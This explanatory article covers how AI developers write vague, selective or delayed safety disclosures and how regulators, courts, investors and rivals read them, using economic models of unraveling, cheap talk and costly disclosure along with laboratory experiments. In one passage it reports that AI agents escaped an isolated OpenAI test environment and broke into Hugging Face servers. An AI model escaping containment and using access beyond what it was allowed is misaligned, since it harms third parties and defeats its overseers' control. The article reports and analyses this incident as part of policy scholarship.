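# Vague and selective safety disclosures by AI developers, and how regulators, courts and rivals read them

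## What AI developers publish about safety, and who reads it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models. A developer may use them to explain which dangerous abilities it tests for (such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer systems), what the tests found, and which safeguards it added before release. Outsiders have few other sources, because the developer holds the model, runs most of the tests and decides how much of the results to publish, within limits set by a handful of recent laws. Some of these documents are public and others go only to a government office, so a finding missing from one may appear in full in another.

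### From model cards to statutes

The practice began when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, that developers publish a standard record of one or two pages with each trained model, giving its intended uses, its limits and its performance for different groups of people. They were concerned about biased software, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, and they added that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would report publicly on what their models could and could not do. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve developers published policies on catastrophic risk, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers'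 Frontier Safety Frameworks*. These steps were all voluntary, and the first statutory duties in the United States came with California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for more legislation, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

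### The documents over a model's life

A developer publishes its safety framework first, usually well before the model it will apply to. The framework is the developer's own policy on catastrophic risk, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its core is a set of conditional promises. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers promise to have safeguards of a stated strength in place if tests show that a model has passed a stated threshold of dangerous ability, and to pause if they cannot reach that strength. They found that most developers qualify serious steps such as a pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires them of large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing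 operations. In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office.

Developers release a model with a system card (or model card), which descends from the 2018 proposal and began as a voluntary practice. The developer writes the card, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards surround it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published with a programming model in February, shows how developers typically tie a card to a framework. OpenAI said it would treat the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level in its framework that triggers extra safeguards. It also said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

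California's SB 53, whose text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". Developers may include the report in their system card, so there is often no separate document. A single card can therefore contain both material the law requires and material the developer volunteered, without marking which is which.

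Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Periodic risk reports deal mainly with this internal use. California requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. Some risk reports are voluntary and public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, for which Anthropic shared internal material with the outside evaluator METR and answered its questions. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed that California require risk reports at least every six months, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic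 и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). These reports would also cover internal models that are substantially more capable than the public ones.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The reports are not made public, apart from an anonymised yearly summary that starts in 2027. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the break-in to be below the reporting threshold. SB 53 did not require a public announcement, but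 OpenAI made one on 21 July and later published a technical report and an independent one.

A company that sells shares to the American public must also file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This includes a prospectus, which the company writes with its lawyers and banks and which must set out the main risks to the business. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version followed in late October. Its risk factors run to about 94 pages, by the count in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and include the possibility that the company's models act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Despite this length, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing the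 danger down to sound like a normal company.

### Silence, delay, vagueness, selection, redaction and falsehood

Critics often call a safety report "incomplete" or "opaque" without saying in what way, although that greatly affects what a reader can infer. Suppose a developer runs 100 trials in which people without scientific training try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure using a model. The model gives them real help in 30 trials. A content filter is on in 40 trials, and all 30 cases of help occur in the 60 trials without the filter.

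The plain statement would be "The model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials." It doesn't give a figure for how novices do with only a search engine, but it does give readers a number to ask about. Each sentence below is a substitute for that statement.

| Form | What the developer prints | What the reader can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | "In trials before the March release, the model helped novices in 30 of 100 cases." (Printed in July.) | The whole result, four months after the public began to use the model |
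| Redaction | "The model helped novices in ███ of 100 trials. We have removed the figure for public safety." | That a figure exists, and the reason given for hiding it |
| Selection | "With our content filter on, the model helped novices in 0 of 40 trials." | A true figure for 40 trials, and nothing about the other 60 |
| Vagueness | "The model gave novices some help in our trials." | That the number is above zero; 3 would fit, and so would 90 |
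| Silence | "This card covers our tests of coding, mathematics and translation." | Nothing about novices, not even whether anyone ran the trials |
| Falsehood | "The model did not help novices in any trial." | Nothing, and the reader now believes something untrue |

On the day a model is released, readers can't tell silence from delay, and those who must decide that week whether to buy, regulate or copy the model can't wait to find out. Redaction is also easily mistaken for silence because the number is missing in both cases, but with a redaction readers can see where material was removed. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, so a regulator knows what to ask for.

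The vague sentence in the table is too broad to mislead anyone who notices how broad it is. The selective sentence is dangerous because it is exact. "0 of 40" looks candid, but the rate without the filter was one in two. Real hedges can be harder to classify. OpenAI's statement about GPT‑5.3‑Codex, taken alone, could describe a model just short of the High threshold or one well past it, so it is vague about the test result. It was clear about the decision, though, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards either way.

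### Four readers of the same page

Mitchell and colleagues expected the readers of a model card to include policymakers, other developers and people affected by a model, who might use the card "to pursue remedies". They did not list investors. Today regulators, courts, investors and rival developers all have reasons to read the same card, and they look for different things.

A regulator wants to check the claim and to learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. The evidence is also meant to inform future laws, at a time when officials know too little to write detailed rules. A regulator who read "30 of 100" would ask who the novices were, what counted as help, and whether the result crossed a threshold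 in the developer's own framework.

Courts usually read a developer's safety disclosures only after some harm, when one side in a dispute presents them. The main question is then whether the developer's public statements matched what it knew when it made them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that the full extent of its violations remains unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has investigated the problem openly and that every major AI laboratory has encountered it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

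To an investor, the 30 trials might mean a late release, expensive safeguards or a lawsuit. Safety work itself can also count as a business risk. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic telling prospective shareholders that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors.

Rivals read safety disclosures to learn what a developer's models can do and how it built them. A strong result in one field shows them what is now possible, and details of how the developer achieved it may save them months. Charnock and colleagues give two examples from companies' internal use of their models. Information about which models a company runs, and on how much computing power, could reveal a new training run well before release, and a visible shift of computing power towards in-house research could push competitors to speed up their own.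 The details a regulator needs to check a claim are therefore often the ones competitors most want. The researchers suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outside reviewers, which leaves the public with less detail.

### Legal terms

Lawyers have their own vocabulary for incomplete statements, and four of its terms come up constantly in disputes over safety reports.

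A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable reader's decision. A wrong entry in a card's list of supported languages would rarely be material, but the 30 trials probably would be, at least to an investor if they threatened to delay a release. SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

A half-truth, such as the selective sentence about the content filter, is literally true but misleads because of what it omits. In many settings, a company may legally say nothing about a subject, but once it chooses to speak, it must give a fuller account.

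Puffery is praise so general that courts don't treat it as a factual claim. "We hold ourselves to the highest standards of safety" would probably qualify, since no test could show it to be wrong. "We monitor every test session" is a factual claim, because the developer's own logs could show it to be false. In court, the parties often argue mainly about whether a statement is puffery or a factual claim.

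Discovery lets each side in a lawsuit question witnesses under oath and compel the other to hand over relevant emails, test logs and drafts, usually under a court order that keeps trade secrets from the public. Redacting a passage from a published system card does not protect it from discovery. State prosecutors can also demand documents before they sue, with an investigative subpoena, though they may receive little of use. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the trade publication CyberScoop, the state says in its complaint that it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

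## When silence counts as bad news, and when it does not

Most readers of a safety report can't force the developer to disclose more. If a developer leaves a result out of its system card, a customer or a rival can only guess what it was, and the omission is part of the evidence. Economists have studied this kind of guess since the early 1980s, mostly in work about companies and investors. They started from the argument that staying silent should protect almost nobody. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each make this argument for a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

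### Why silence should collapse

Suppose an evaluation gives every model a safety score between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), with all scores equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and either publishes it or says nothing. Readers value each developer at the score they expect its model to have, and each developer wants the highest value.

If nobody publishes at first, readers can't tell developers apart, so they value each one at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones all have scores between 0 and 0.5, so readers value silence at 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, which lowers the value of silence to 0.125. Each round halves it again, until only a developer with a score of exactly 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. The rounds don't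 have to actually take place, because a developer that foresees the outcome publishes at once, and readers treat any remaining silence as a score of 0.

The argument depends on four assumptions. It assumes that publishing carries no expense or risk, and that readers can verify a published score, so a developer can't invent one. It also assumes that readers know every developer has a score, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence, as developers expect them to. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI safety. A developer may never have run the test, may fear the consequences of publishing, or may describe the result in words that nobody can check, and readers may not notice that anything is missing.

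### A developer that may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that everyone has a result. In the example, some developers now have no score because they never ran the evaluation, and they can't prove it. Someone with bad evidence can then pretend to have none, as Jiang (2019) explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*.

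Let p be the probability, as the reader sees it, that a developer holds a result. Let t be the disclosure threshold: developers with scores above t publish and those below t stay silent. The silent group is then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers has no result, and their models would score 0.5 on average. A share pt has a result below t, and those results average t/2. Readers value silence at the weighted average of the two:

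value of silence = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer with a score of exactly t gains nothing either way, so the value of silence must equal t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

With 100 developers and p = 0.75, t is 1/3. Twenty-five developers have no result. Of the 75 that have one, a third (25) scored below 1/3 and hide it. Readers therefore see 50 silent developers, half of whom are hiding a result. The average score in the silent group is 1/3, so no developer would gain by switching between silence and disclosure.

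The same formula gives the make-up of the silent group at other values of p.

| Probability of holding evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p, the probability that a developer has a test result, rises, fewer developers stay silent and readers value the silent ones less. But even at p = 0.96, where t = 1/6, one in six developers with a result can hide it. This lowers the value readers place on developers that never tested. At p = 0.75, readers value untested developers at 1/3, although their models would average 0.5 if tested, and assign the same 1/3 to a silent developer that scored 0.

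If a developer has promised in a safety framework to run a particular test, readers have good reason to think it has the result, so silence about that test should count for more than silence about one it never mentioned. The same reasoning applies to gaps in an otherwise full report. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study of omissions, gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. Only investors who know about the Boston shops can infer that the results there were probably poor.

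Publishing more does not necessarily settle the doubt. In Jiang's example, a new hedge fund trades with its own money before it approaches outside investors. The manager shows them a trading record, but they don't know when trading began, so the manager can cut off a bad early stretch. Even a long record might have worse weeks before it. An AI developer that reports only the last few rounds of testing puts its readers in a similar position. Jiang also found that managers in the model sometimes leave in early losses they could have cut, because investors judge the shortest records so harshly that some managers do better with a longer, less flattering one. Investors understand this, so the extra losses don't change their opinion. A few unflattering results in a system card are therefore weak evidence that the developer has published everything.

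### A cost of publishing

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) also assumes that everyone has a result, but adds a cost, c, to publishing it. This cost is measured on the same scale as the score, and might come from plaintiffs who quote the result in a lawsuit or competitors who learn from it.

A developer with score x now gets x − c if it publishes. If every developer below t stays silent, their scores average t/2, and that is the value of silence. At the threshold the two must be equal:

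t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and readers value silence at 0.2. A developer with a score of 0.35 stays silent even though readers then undervalue it by 0.15, because publishing would leave it with 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 it gets from silence. This can't happen in Dye's version, where a developer that hides a result is always better off than it would be if readers knew the truth. Once c reaches 0.5, no developer publishes, so readers learn nothing from silence.

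The two obstacles together raise the threshold more than either does alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that includes both. With p = 0.75 and c = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the doubt alone and 0.4 for the cost alone. More than half of the developers with a result would then withhold it.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a cost that only the company knows, which is infinite for a company with no result. They show that, contrary to much of the literature, a positive cost doesn't always stop unraveling. If disastrous results are common enough, readers think so badly of silent companies that even those with poor results publish despite the cost, to set themselves apart. This doesn't arise in the example, where scores can't fall below 0, but the harm from an AI model has no such clear limit. Some versions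 of their model have more than one stable outcome, including full disclosure and partial silence, and in those versions the size of the cost alone doesn't determine what companies do.

One study tested models of costly disclosure on companies' forecasts of their own earnings. A substantial share of the forecasts were bad news, which models with a single fixed cost of publishing would rule out. The estimates suggest that this cost is high on average and varies widely between companies. When a company leaves out a result, readers therefore have to consider that the result may be poor, or that it may be decent but unusually costly to publish.

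### Readers who don't draw the conclusion

In all of these versions readers still reason perfectly. Suppose instead that a share n of them take silence at face value and assume an average score of 0.5, while the others work out that silent developers average t/2. Publishing is free again and every developer has a score. If a developer cares about the average opinion of its readers, the threshold is where

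t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n / (1 + n).

If half of the readers are naive, t is 1/3, the same threshold as in the earlier case with a one-in-four chance of having no result. If all readers are naive, every developer with a below-average score stays silent.

There is some field evidence that many people don't treat silence as bad news. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) lists several industries in which sellers with poor results stay silent. Makers of fatty salad dressings don't volunteer the fat content, and film studios avoid showing weak films to critics before release. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. The films that studios had kept from critics were worse than average, yet they earned roughly 20 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than comparable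 films with advance reviews. The obvious explanation is that many filmgoers didn't ask why there were no reviews. Studios chose which films to hide, though, so the hidden films may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed.

### Ranges instead of scores

Instead of staying silent, a developer that doesn't want to publish its exact score can publish a range that contains it, such as "between 0.4 and 1", or more naturally "at least 0.4". The statement is true and readers can verify it, but the range covers most of the scale.

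A sceptical reader assumes the lowest score in a disclosed range. Suppose readers instead took the midpoint and valued "at least 0.4" at 0.7. Every developer scoring above 0.7 would then do better to disclose a narrower range or its exact score. Only developers scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 would still say "at least 0.4", and their average is 0.55. Those above 0.55 would then disclose more precisely too, and so on until readers valued the statement at 0.4. This is the same unraveling that happens with silence, which amounts to a range from 0 to 1. If readers always assume the lowest score, a developer will set the bottom of its range as high as it truthfully can, at its actual score, which makes the readers' assumption correct.

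Vagueness is harmless if all readers are perfectly sceptical, because they take "at least 0.4" to mean 0.4, but it helps the developer if some readers are naive. Suppose half of all readers take the midpoint of the range. If a developer with a score of 0.4 publishes "at least 0.4", the sceptics still rate it 0.4, but the others rate it 0.7. Its average rating is 0.55, compared with 0.4 if it publishes the exact figure. Deversi and colleagues use a model in which sceptics don't punish vagueness, and it predicts that every developer except the very worst will publish a range from its true score to the top of the scale. Silence is worth choosing only for developers with low scores.

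The sceptic's rule, applied strictly, would be harsh on real system cards. If a developer writes that a model gave novices "some help" in 100 trials, the sceptic would assume it helped in all 100. That is reasonable only if the developer has an exact count and could have published it. Deversi and colleagues point out that an organisation may be vague because it is uncertain itself, and that forcing it to give a number would then make readers too confident. OpenAI's statement that it couldn't rule out a High cybersecurity rating for GPT‑5.3‑Codex may have been vague for this reason. This is Dye's problem again, except that readers are now unsure how precisely the developer knows its own result.

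### Claims that nobody can check

So far we have assumed that false statements are impossible or too risky. But many sentences in safety reports, such as "We are confident that the model is safe to release", contain no result that an outsider could compare with a log. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies statements like this, which economists call cheap talk because nobody can verify them and making them carries no direct penalty.

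In the example, every developer wants the highest possible value whatever its score, so cheap talk conveys nothing. If readers rewarded the word "safe", every developer would use it, including the one with a score of 0. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) note in *Complex Disclosure* that the prediction under a strong conflict of interest is full disclosure if readers can verify what they are told, but no information if they can't.

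Crawford and Sobel were more interested in milder conflicts. Suppose a developer wants readers to overrate its model by 0.1 but no more, perhaps because customers who trusted it too much would use it for work it can't do safely. Exact claims still fail, because if readers believed them, a developer with a score of 0.5 would claim 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then claim more. Broad categories do work. Suppose "low" means any score from 0 to 0.3 and "high" means any score from 0.3 to 1. Readers estimate the score at 0.15 when they see "low" and 0.65 when they see "high". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each, so it has no preference between the words. Every developer below 0.3 prefers "low" and every developer above 0.3 prefers "high", so they all report the correct category.

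In this example, readers wouldn't believe a vocabulary finer than two words at a bias of 0.1, and once the bias reaches 0.25 they wouldn't believe even two. A developer in this position uses vague words because readers wouldn't believe precise ones, not because it wants to deceive anyone. Pressing for a more exact statement can remedy a vague range when readers can verify the answer, but it doesn't help here, because making an unverifiable claim more exact gives readers no more reason to believe it.

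### Experiments on silence and vagueness

Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave as these models predict, because the experimenter knows what the silent party was hiding. In the usual design, a sender sees a secret number and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one, whatever the number is.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, let senders either reveal the true number or say nothing. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers judged silence too favourably unless they were told the true number after each of many rounds. With that feedback, behaviour moved towards the unraveling prediction.

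Deversi and colleagues used a similar game to compare silence with vagueness. In 2017, they recruited 158 people at a laboratory in Munich. Each person played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each round. The secret number was a whole number from 0 to 5. In one version, with 78 participants, senders could reveal the exact number or stay silent. In the other, with 80 participants, they could also send any range that contained the number, such as "2 to 5". After each round, everyone learned the true number and the guess.

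In the version where senders could only reveal the exact number or stay silent, they almost never revealed a 0 or a 1. They revealed a 2 in 40 per cent of cases and the three highest numbers in more than 80 per cent. The hidden numbers averaged about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.65, so senders benefited from staying silent.

When senders could send ranges, they used them much as the theory predicts. Those with a 3 most often sent "3 to 5" and those with a 4 sent "4 to 5". Senders disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds, compared with 51.5 per cent in the other version, though what they disclosed was less informative. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, where the model's sceptical reader would guess, and at the midpoint, where its naive reader would. On their main measure, the researchers found that 57 per cent of receivers hardly ever chose the midpoint, and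 classed the rest as naive. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was only about an eighth of the way up.

Receivers improved with practice. In the version with ranges, their average guess fell from 32 per cent of the way up in the first five rounds to 19 per cent in the last five. In the exact-or-silent version, it fell from 38 to 27 per cent. Their guesses were still too generous at the end of both versions.

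Banning vague statements pushes some senders into silence, which could offset the benefit to receivers. Deversi and colleagues therefore compared the size of receivers' mistakes with and without a ban. Naive receivers did better under the ban, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, though the difference could have been chance. Across all receivers, the ban reduced mistakes by only 0.06 of a point, which was not statistically significant. The reduction grew to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers looked only at rounds in which senders had followed the predicted strategy. They chose that restriction after seeing the results, so this result is weaker evidence than the finding about naive receivers.

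### Needless complexity

A developer can also obscure a result by publishing it in full in a long technical document that makes it hard to extract. American companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission grew from an average of about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to *Complex Disclosure*, and General Electric's report for 2014 ran to 257 pages. Some of that length is unavoidable, but Jin and colleagues designed their experiment so that any extra length was avoidable.

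In a laboratory experiment at Harvard Business School, 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, each played 30 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to a receiver, but could choose how. The simplest report was the number itself, while a complex one was a table of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to read the table and guess the number. If receivers treated complexity as a bad sign, senders with good numbers would keep their reports simple, and complexity would unravel just as silence does.

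When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72 per cent of senders used tables of at least 15 numbers, and most chose the maximum of 20. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72 per cent used five numbers or fewer. Receivers guessed too high by 1.2 on average when the number was 1 and by 0.9 when it was 2. They learned the right answer after every round. Feedback of this kind had been enough to make people sceptical of silence, but these receivers kept overestimating low numbers in complex reports throughout the session.

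After the game the researchers asked participants what the average number behind the most complex reports had been. The average answer was 2.5. The true figure was 3.6, and the average guess during the game had been 4.2. So most participants knew that senders tended to use complex reports to hide low numbers, and even overestimated the tendency, but they didn't use this knowledge when guessing. Only 12.6 per cent had beliefs that were too favourable. Jin and colleagues think that overconfidence explains much of the remaining error. In a separate arithmetic test, about a third of participants thought they had done better than they had. Someone who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers, gets 7 and trusts the sum won't consider that senders with a 7 rarely send such a table.

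### From student subjects to expert readers

A regulator's technical staff or a rival's research team should be harder to fool than these participants. They have weeks, whereas the Harvard participants had a minute. They can also compare a developer's new system card with its last one, notice that a test has disappeared and ask about it. The experiments paired strangers to prevent this. The share of naive receivers in Munich is therefore not an estimate of the share among professional readers. But developers are also more skilled than student senders. They can have lawyers and communications staff go over each sentence, and Deversi and colleagues expect professionals to choose their disclosures more cunningly than the study's participants did.

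Expert knowledge doesn't remove overconfidence either. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated their own performance more on harder tasks, and judging a biological-risk evaluation is much harder than adding up 20 numbers. An expert who can follow every table in a 200-page card may be especially inclined to trust a conclusion drawn from it without asking why the developer presented the result that way.

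The experiments also simplify what a complex report means. In the Harvard game, complexity never helped the receiver, so a long table was always a reason for suspicion. In a system card, an expert may need the detail. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that companies' reports don't simply become more complex as performance gets worse. Managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform, and readers differ in how much of it they can use, so the same passage may inform a specialist and confuse a journalist. Vague ranges also affect readers differently. In the theory behind *Spin Doctors*, more senders say something when they may use ranges, so sceptical readers learn more, but naive readers learn less. Deversi and colleagues compare this to scientific papers, which have to serve both expert referees and the general public.

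Some experts may not analyse a disclosure even when they could understand it. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which players are rewarded for matching each other's choices, as investors often are when a share price depends on what everyone else believes. Players who could understand an additional disclosure were less likely to analyse it, especially if they thought the others wouldn't understand it. An investor may therefore ignore a worrying table in a system card because other investors are ignoring it. A regulator has less reason to ignore it, since its job is to find out what is true.

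The largest difference may be in feedback. Receivers in Munich found out after every round what the sender had been hiding, which made them more sceptical. Professional readers of safety reports seldom learn what an omitted test had found, unless an incident or a lawsuit reveals it years later, so they can read hundreds of cards without discovering that they judged omissions too generously.

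## How the threat of lawsuits changes what is disclosed

If a lawsuit reveals that a developer omitted a result, the developer may be held responsible for the omission as well as for any harm. The examples so far have left out this risk. In them, publishing a result could hurt the developer, while withholding it could only lower readers' opinion of the developer.

The developer whose model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials faces legal risk whether or not it publishes that figure. If it does and someone later uses the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can quote the system card to show that the company knew of the danger when it released the model. This risk is part of c, the cost of disclosure. If the developer leaves the figure out and the lawyers find it in the company's files, they can accuse it of hiding a known danger. The expected penalty for concealment, k, depends on how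 harsh the punishment would be and how likely the result is to come out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that makers of medicines, medical devices, cars and tobacco have all faced litigation over undisclosed risks.

### Weighing the two risks

In the earlier example with a cost of publishing, where every developer has a result, disclosing a score of x was worth x − c and silence was worth t/2. The penalty lowers the value of silence to t/2 − k, so at the threshold

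t − c = t/2 − k, so t = 2(c − k).

With c = 0.2 and no penalty, the threshold t is 0.4, as before. A penalty of k = 0.1 lowers it to 0.2, so developers with scores between 0.2 and 0.4 now publish, and the silent share drops from 40 to 20 per cent. At k = 0.2 the threshold reaches 0 and every developer publishes, so raising k further has no effect.

Only the gap between c and k affects the threshold. If a new law raised both by 0.1, every developer would be worse off, but the threshold would stay the same. So in this model, whether more lawsuits produce more disclosure depends on whether the new suits fall harder on developers that published a danger or on those that hid one. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for the same thing in their model by letting the cost of disclosure fall below zero when a company faces a penalty for silence.

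The formula simplifies by assuming that every developer has a result and that c and k are the same for all results. Both c and k are probably larger for bad results, because a plaintiff has little use for good ones.

It also treats k as money lost, like a fine that goes to the state. Damages often go to the readers, for example to investors who overpaid for shares. Those readers then worry less about what a silent company may be hiding, because they expect compensation. Dye showed in 2017 that higher damages can therefore reduce disclosure. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) set out this result and partly dispute it in *Damages and Materiality*. In the earlier case, where publishing is free and a quarter of developers have no result, the threshold was 0.33. If buyers can later recover half of what they overpaid a developer that hid its result, the threshold rises to 0.39, and it approaches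 0.5 as the recoverable share approaches the whole. A developer with a result just below the threshold owes almost nothing in damages, yet benefits from the higher price buyers now pay all silent developers.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski argue that the paradox can reverse over time. In their model, managers receive private results at random moments between compulsory reports, and investors lower their valuation of the company a little for each day of silence. If damages are high enough and courts ignore small omissions, managers start publishing everything they learn. For AI developers, the paradox should matter most in suits by customers and shareholders, because they both judge the developer's silence and receive the damages. State fines and damages paid to strangers harmed by the model do not insure them.

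### The choice not to test

A developer that fears both c and k can avoid them by never running the test.

In the earlier case, where three-quarters of developers have tested and publishing is free, a developer that tests will publish any score above 1/3 and withhold the rest. Readers value silence at 1/3, so a developer can expect about 0.56 on average if it tests and 1/3 if it doesn't. The test is therefore worth about 0.22 to it, before subtracting the cost of running it. If the law requires every developer with a result to publish it, readers take silence to mean that there was no test and value it at 0.5. A developer that tests also expects 0.5 on average, so the test is worth nothing to it.

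Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion in a fuller model, where companies can pay to learn how much harm their product will cause. A company can use this information to adjust its price, so the information has some value even under a duty to publish, but always less than when disclosure is voluntary. The duty stops companies from hiding bad results. It also improves the standing of companies that never looked, because nobody suspects them of hiding anything.

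Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes better use of existing test results, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to produce more of them. But the extra results that reach the public under the voluntary rule are all favourable, and the benefit in their economic model comes from consumers buying more of a product they now know is safe. With AI models, unfavourable results are often more useful. Polinsky and Shavell also assume, for simplicity, that a company chooses its precautions before it learns how dangerous its product is. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability can add a safeguard or hold the model back, even if it tells nobody, so a rule that discourages testing could do more damage than their economic model implies.

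Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had been more favourable to mandatory disclosure. He concluded that sellers should have a duty to disclose, and that voluntary disclosure makes them investigate too much, partly because some of what they learn is only advance knowledge that doesn't help anyone improve the product. In both papers the freedom to stay silent encourages testing, but they differ on whether the extra testing is worthwhile. In the later model, companies under a duty to disclose usually test too little because they keep only part of the benefit of the information, exactly half if the demand curve is a straight line.

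Developers also tend to have suspicions before they test anything. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome when sellers already know more than buyers. Polinsky and Shavell note that if companies differ in what they expect to find, consumers will treat a decision not to investigate as a bad sign.

The threat of lawsuits makes it more attractive to avoid testing. In the formula above, a penalty of 0.2 was enough to make every developer publish because every developer had a result. If readers believe that a silent developer has not tested, they value its silence at 0.5. With c = 0.2, a developer with the worst possible score would then publish only if the penalty k were at least 0.7. A penalty that large would make every developer with a result publish it. But a developer that tested would expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while one that never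 tested would still get 0.5.

Requiring the test is the obvious remedy, but real testing rules are far from perfect. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would have no such drawback if the government could regulate testing perfectly. They give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Similarly, mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. SB 53 lets large AI developers design their own assessments, which gives them at least as much room to leave risks untested.

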